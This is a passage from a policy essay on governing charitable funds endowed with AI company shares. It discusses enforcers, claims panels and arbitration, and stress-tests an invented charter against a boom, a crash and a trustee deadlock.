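In December 2009, after thirteen years of litigation, the government settled for $3.4 billion. About $1.4 billion was for the account holders, and most of the rest was to buy back small shares of land from willing owners. Congress took another year to approve the deal. Cobell died in October 2011, 14 months before the first $1,000 payments went out.

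Proper accounts would have prevented most of this litigation. If the department had sent each owner a regular statement listing her parcel, the tenant, the rent and her share, she could have asked about a missing payment within months, while the lease still existed and the tenant could confirm what he had paid. Statements would not have stopped an official from leasing land too cheaply, but owners could have compared their rents with their neighbours'. Even at $50 per account, the statements would have cost about $15 million a year, so $1.4 billion would have paid for about 93 years of them.

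An AI fund that pays individuals should record every claim and payment from its first day and keep a copy of the records with its custodian. Its charter can also provide that if the fund has lost the relevant record, whoever decides the dispute must presume that the beneficiary is right, so that poor bookkeeping counts against the trustees.

### Enforcers and standing for a defined group

Cobell's group had standing and named accounts, and won a favourable ruling within four years, but took another decade to get a settlement. Beneficiaries need someone who can see the records before a dispute becomes a lawsuit. An enforcer can do this if the charter lets them see any document, question trustees and go to court. The Cayman Islands' law on purpose trusts gives enforcers broadly these rights, but it generally stops beneficiaries from suing unless they are enforcers themselves. A founder who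 picks a friend as sole enforcer therefore removes nearly all outside control.

The enforcer also needs a budget that the trustees can't cut. For a $74 billion fund, 0.01% a year is $7.4 million, enough for a small team of lawyers and accountants. The charter should require the fund to pay this automatically, and should let a court or named outside bodies appoint the enforcer for a single fixed term. A court should also be able to replace an enforcer who neglects the work or brings cases for publicity.

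As a backup, the charter can give a defined group standing to sue, such as any 500 people who have received payments, or a union that represents them. England's rule for local charities is a useful model. Any two inhabitants of the area can bring a case, but they first need permission from the Charity Commission, the national regulator, or from a judge. This step removes weak complaints without leaving the decision to one official.

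The owner of a Delaware LLC can do something similar, because Delaware lets an LLC agreement give rights to people who are not parties to it. Anthropic could give a workers' organisation the right to inspect its fund's accounts and to sue if managers break the spending rules. The agreement would also have to say that these rights can't be removed without the organisation's consent.

Written reasons would help all of these people. Trustees should publish them for large grants and send each rejected applicant a short letter stating the rule they applied, the facts they relied on and how to appeal. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the contract language that defines the foundation's approval rights over safety. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the foundation failed to use a power or never had it.

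### Claims panels and arbitration

Most disputes about individual payments are too small to be worth taking to court. Suppose a fund pays $5,000 each to 200,000 workers, and 10,000 other people appeal after being refused. A worker who had to hire a lawyer could easily spend more than the $5,000 she was claiming. If a panel could decide each appeal for $400, all 10,000 would cost $4 million, or 0.4% of the $1 billion that the fund pays out.

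After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a compensation fund under an independent official, Kenneth Feinberg. It paid about $7 billion to some 5,500 people in less than three years, and about 97% of eligible families of the dead took part, although they had to give up the right to sue the airlines. Feinberg later handled claims over the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but BP, the oil company responsible, paid his firm. In 2011 a judge ordered BP to stop describing him as neutral. A company that sets up an AI fund should therefore not choose or pay the panel that hears complaints about the fund. The fund can pay the panel from a fixed budget, and an outside body can appoint its members.

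Arbitration, in which the parties accept the decision of a private judge, suits larger disputes, such as one between trustees or between the fund and its founder. It is usually faster than a court and lets the parties choose someone who understands trusts. It may not bind beneficiaries, because they never signed the charter. The Texas Supreme Court held in 2013 that a man who had accepted the benefits of a trust was bound by its arbitration clause, but courts elsewhere have disagreed. An arbitration clause probably doesn't bind an attorney general. Arbitration is normally private, so the charter should require the fund to publish the decisions, with personal details removed.

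### Keeping payments going during a dispute

A charter can require the fund to set aside only the amount in dispute. If a fund plans to pay out $1 billion this year and someone challenges $50 million in grants, the other $950 million should go out on time. If trustees are fighting over their seats, the custodian can make the regular payments using the last approved list. A court can still order the fund to stop all payments, but it is less likely to do so if the charter offers a narrower option.

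The charter should name a person who can break a deadlock and set a date by which that person must act. Leaving a deadlock to a court can end badly. In 2015 a Delaware judge ordered the sale of TransPerfect, a profitable translation company, because its two main owners could not work together. A default distribution prevents deadlock over yearly payments, but the trustees still need a way to settle questions such as whether to sell a large block of shares.

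### When challenges do harm

The main argument against easy challenges is that they drain the fund and make trustees timid. California's Supreme Court was worried about the drain on money in 1964, when it wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation" by the general public. A lawsuit that costs $3 million would use up 60% of a year's payments at a $100 million fund that pays out 5%, but less than 0.1% at a $74 billion fund with the same payout rate. The largest AI funds can therefore afford many challenges.

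Timidity is probably the greater danger for these funds. Trustees who expect a lawsuit over every unusual grant may give to famous universities, because nobody gets into trouble for funding them, instead of trying a new cash programme for people who have lost their jobs. This harm is hard to measure because nobody records the grants that trustees were afraid to make. The charter can reduce the harm by protecting trustees from personal liability for honest mistakes and by limiting challenges to broken rules, conflicts of interest and failures to consider the evidence. Someone who merely thinks the money would have done more good elsewhere should be able to write to the trustees but not sue them.

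Trustees also shouldn't have unlimited use of the fund's money to defend themselves. The fund can pay their reasonable legal costs at first, on condition that they repay it if a court finds they acted dishonestly. It can pay a challenger's costs too, if the enforcer or a judge agrees the complaint deserves a hearing. A rival company with standing could still bring a case at its own expense, but it would need the same permission to proceed as everyone else.

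## Testing a draft charter against a boom, a crash and a deadlock

A founder who has chosen a payout floor, a selling schedule and a default distribution still doesn't know how they will work together. The easiest way to find out is to test the draft charter on paper against a few extreme years before anyone signs it. The fund and figures below are invented.

### The draft charter

The invented fund opens with one billion shares in a single AI company, worth $100 each, or $100 billion in all. It exists to help 10 million workers in occupations that AI has affected. Its charter has four main rules:

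- The trustees must pay out at least 5% of the fund's average value at the last three yearly valuations.
- The fund sells 100 million shares a year, a tenth of the original holding. Whatever it doesn't pay out goes into bonds and a broad mix of other companies.
- Five of the seven trustees must approve the yearly spending plan.
- If they haven't approved one by December 31, the custodian pays the year's minimum to the 10 million workers in equal shares.

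To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the trustees pay only the minimum, the other investments neither gain nor lose value, and the fund's sales don't move the share price. Valuations take place each January 1, and the first average uses $100 billion for each of the two years before the fund opened.

In the boom, the share price is $100 in the first year, $200 in the second and $300 in the third. In the crash, it drops to $30 just before the first valuation and stays there. In the deadlock, it stays at $100 but the trustees never agree on a plan. The table gives amounts in billions of dollars.

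| Case and year | Fund on January 1 | Payment | Payment as a share of the fund | Fund on December 31 | Which rule acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom, year 1 | 100.0 | 5.0 | 5.0% | 95.0 | Floor and selling schedule |
| Boom, year 2 | 185.0 | 6.4 | 3.5% | 178.6 | Averaging holds the payment down |
| Boom, year 3 | 258.6 | 9.1 | 3.5% | 249.5 | Averaging holds the payment down |
| Crash, year 1 | 30.0 | 3.8 | 12.8% | 26.2 | Floor forces extra sales |
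| Crash, year 2 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 9.9% | 23.6 | Averaging keeps the payment high |
| Crash, year 3 | 23.6 | 1.3 | 5.6% | 22.2 | Floor, now close to normal |
| Deadlock, year 1 | 100.0 | 5.0 | 5.0% | 95.0 | Default distribution |
| Deadlock, year 2 | 95.0 | 4.9 | 5.2% | 90.1 | Default distribution |
| Deadlock, year 3 | 90.1 | 4.8 | 5.3% | 85.3 | Default distribution |

### The boom

Payments nearly double in the boom, but they drop to 3.5% of the fund because the average still includes years when the shares were cheaper. The charter therefore doesn't guarantee 5%, as a founder might assume. It could set a minimum payment of 4% of the latest valuation, which would give the workers about $2.2 billion more over the three years.

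That amendment would make the trustees pay out 48% more in the second year than in the first, so they would have to expand their programmes very quickly and perhaps shrink them again soon afterwards. Lilly Endowment, an Indiana foundation built on shares in the drug maker Eli Lilly, has faced a similar jump. Its assets grew by about 29% in 2024, to $79.9 billion, so it had to give away nearly $3.6 billion in 2025, up from $2.3 billion the year before, according to Bloomberg's *Lilly Endowment Hits $80 Billion, Topping Gates as Largest in US* (2025).

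The selling schedule also reduces the fund's gains in a boom. The invented fund ended the boom with $249.5 billion, which is $16.8 billion less than the $266.3 billion it would have had if it had sold only enough shares to cover the same payments. Even with steady selling, the company still made up 84% of the fund, because the remaining shares rose so much. If the share price then fell by 70%, to $90, the fund would have $102.5 billion with steady selling, compared with $79.9 billion if it had sold only enough to cover the payments.

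Trustees will find it hard to keep to the schedule while the price is soaring. The founder could amend it so that the fund sells only 50 million shares a year while the price is at least double its opening level, but this would be a bet on the company. By the end of the boom, the fund would be $4.9 billion better off than under the original schedule. If the price doubled again, the fund would be $35 billion ahead, and if the price fell by 70%, it would be $16 billion behind.

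The experience of two foundations that depend on makers of weight-loss drugs suggests that bet is hard to judge. InsuranceNewsNet's *Stock Surge Boosts Lilly Endowment to $100 Billion in Assets* reports that Lilly Endowment still held 92.5 million Eli Lilly shares when its assets reached $100 billion. Novo Holdings (2026), which manages the Novo Nordisk Foundation's wealth, reports that its assets fell from 1,060 billion to 694 billion Danish kroner in 2025, mainly because Novo Nordisk's shares fell. Few people could have predicted which foundation would be better off for keeping its shares. I would leave the schedule alone unless the founder wants the beneficiaries to carry that risk.

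An official may also stop a sale that the charter requires. *Prudence Perverted* (2020) reports that Pennsylvania changed its law after the Hershey dispute to support the attorney general's position, which the paper describes as ill-advised. A founder should check for such powers before relying on a sale schedule.

### The crash

A 70% fall is plausible. Mauboussin and Callahan (2025), in *Drawdowns and Recoveries*, studied more than 6,500 companies listed in the United States between 1985 and 2024. The median company's largest fall in share price was 85%, and about three in four companies had a fall of at least 70%. Trustees may get little warning. J.P. Morgan's *The Agony and the Ecstasy Part IV* (2024) looked at companies whose shares fell by 70% and didn't recover. When their share prices peaked, 54% were profitable, and most analysts were recommending the shares.

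In the invented fund's first year, the floor requires:

5% × (100 + 100 + 30) ÷ 3 = $3.83 billion

The payout is nearly 13% of the $30 billion left after the crash. The scheduled sale of 100 million shares raises only $3 billion, so the trustees have to sell about 28 million more at the low price. Over three years, the fund pays out more than a quarter of that $30 billion.

Many universities use averages like this one, which are normally harmless for a diversified fund but become dangerous when almost everything is in one stock. *Sustaining Missions and Navigating Markets* (Wirick, Witt and Olschwang, 2025) applied a 5% rule with a three-year average to a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds. Between 2000 and 2009, a period with two major downturns, the yearly payment never exceeded 6.3% of the fund.

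A cap on payments helps only if it uses the fund's current value, and several existing limits don't:

- Utah law presumes that spending more than 7% of an endowment's average value over at least three years is imprudent, according to Utah Code's *Rebuttable presumption of imprudence*. The invented fund would pass, because it spends exactly 5% of its average.
- Yale keeps its spending between 4.5% and 6% of the endowment's value two years earlier, according to Firstlinks. In this crash, that would mean paying out 15% to 20% of what was left.
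- The Unitarian Universalist Association's *Endowment Payout Policy* sets a minimum of 4% and a maximum of 6% of the average over the past four quarters. If only the last quarter reflected the crash, the minimum would be 11% of what was left.

The founder could instead cap payments at 7% of the latest valuation. The first payment would then be $2.1 billion, which the scheduled sale would easily cover. But the workers would receive $5.5 billion over three years instead of $7.8 billion, possibly while many of them were losing their jobs. Wirick and colleagues also tested a 7% cap, on a different rule that raises spending with inflation. For a fund that started with $1 billion in 2000, the cap reduced total spending over the decade by $52 million and left the fund $39 million larger, which is not obviously a good trade for the people who needed the money during that decade.

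Without a cap, though, trustees may break the rule. Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2010), in *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*, found that American universities often paid out less than their own policies required after losses, but didn't pay out more than required after gains. In one of their estimates, a 10% loss was associated with a cut of about 8% in that year's payout. The effect came entirely from universities whose endowments were within 10% of their value when the president took office, which suggests that leaders were protecting a number they expected people to judge them by. With a written cap, beneficiaries at least know how deep a cut can go.

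The cap should limit payments without stopping the scheduled sales. Trustees will be tempted to wait for a recovery, but Mauboussin and Callahan's figures imply that only about 35% of companies that fell by 70% or more regained their old peak, and the study leaves out companies that went bankrupt and stopped trading. The recovery rate was 62% among companies whose worst fall was between 70% and 75%, but trustees looking at a 70% loss don't know whether the fall is over.

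The Novo Nordisk Foundation did not have to make large cuts in 2025. It made 10.9 billion kroner in grants, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, or only about 1.6% of its remaining assets. Over the previous ten years, about half of its holding company's results had come from investments outside the Novo companies. Diversifying early is a better way to achieve that stability than keeping the payout rate low, which also keeps money from beneficiaries in good years.

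### The deadlock

Suppose four trustees want to spend the first year's $5 billion on the 500,000 workers who have just lost their jobs, at $10,000 each. The other three want equal payments for all 10 million workers. The plan needs five votes, so the three can block it. On December 31 the custodian sends every worker $500, as the three wanted.

They may be sincere, since a trustee who shared Elon Musk's preference for giving shares directly to the public would think equal payments were right. But the charter gives three trustees more power over the money than four. If nothing changes for three years, the fund pays out $14.7 billion this way, and each worker who lost a job gets about $1,467. The accounts would look healthy throughout, with payments made on time and $85.3 billion left at the end.

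The founder could change the default so that half the money is paid out under the plan with the most votes and half is shared equally. The workers who lost their jobs would then get $5,250 each and the others $250. Neither group of trustees could get everything it wanted by waiting. But the fund would have to run two programmes, and four trustees could direct half the money to their plan without the fifth vote that the charter was meant to require.

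The five-vote rule also conflicts with the rule that trustees step aside when they have a personal interest. If two of the seven step aside, any one of the remaining five can block a decision. The charter could require four votes out of five in that case, but four people could then commit billions of dollars.

A crash and a deadlock could easily happen together, since trustees are more likely to quarrel when money is short. Under the original charter, the custodian would have to pay out the full $3.83 billion, or $383 a worker, because no five trustees could agree to do anything else. The 7% cap should therefore apply automatically, even to the default distribution. That would reduce the payment to $210 a worker. An automatic cap can't take account of how badly people need the money that year, so the charter might let five trustees vote to exceed it.

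### Questions to ask about a real charter

Outsiders can check some of this from public documents. Lilly Endowment's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) includes an auditor's report and lists the year's grants, and its *Schedule 13G*, a form that large shareholders file with the American securities regulator, covers its stake in Eli Lilly. A company's listing documents can be just as useful. Anthropic warned in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that reduce the value of its ordinary shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Anthropic also plans to publish a report on its progress towards its public-benefit mission, as The Straits Times reported in October, but such a report can't replace the fund's charter and accounts.

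1. What would the fund have to pay if its assets fell by 70% tomorrow? Ask for the payout formula and the last three valuations, and do the sum.
2. How much of the fund is in one company, and when must the trustees sell? Ask for the list of holdings, the selling schedule and any lock-up agreement.
3. What share of its current value did the fund pay to final recipients last year? Ask for the audited accounts and the list of payments.
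4. Who gains if the trustees decide nothing? Ask for the default clause and the dates on which the board approved its last three spending plans.
5. How many votes does a decision need when trustees with conflicts step aside? Ask for the voting rules and the register of interests.
6. Can the founder dismiss the trustees, rewrite the charter or take back the assets? Ask for the clauses on removal, amendment and closure, which for a company-owned LLC are in its operating agreement.
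7. Who outside the fund can inspect its records and go to court? Ask for the enforcer's terms of appointment and yearly budget.
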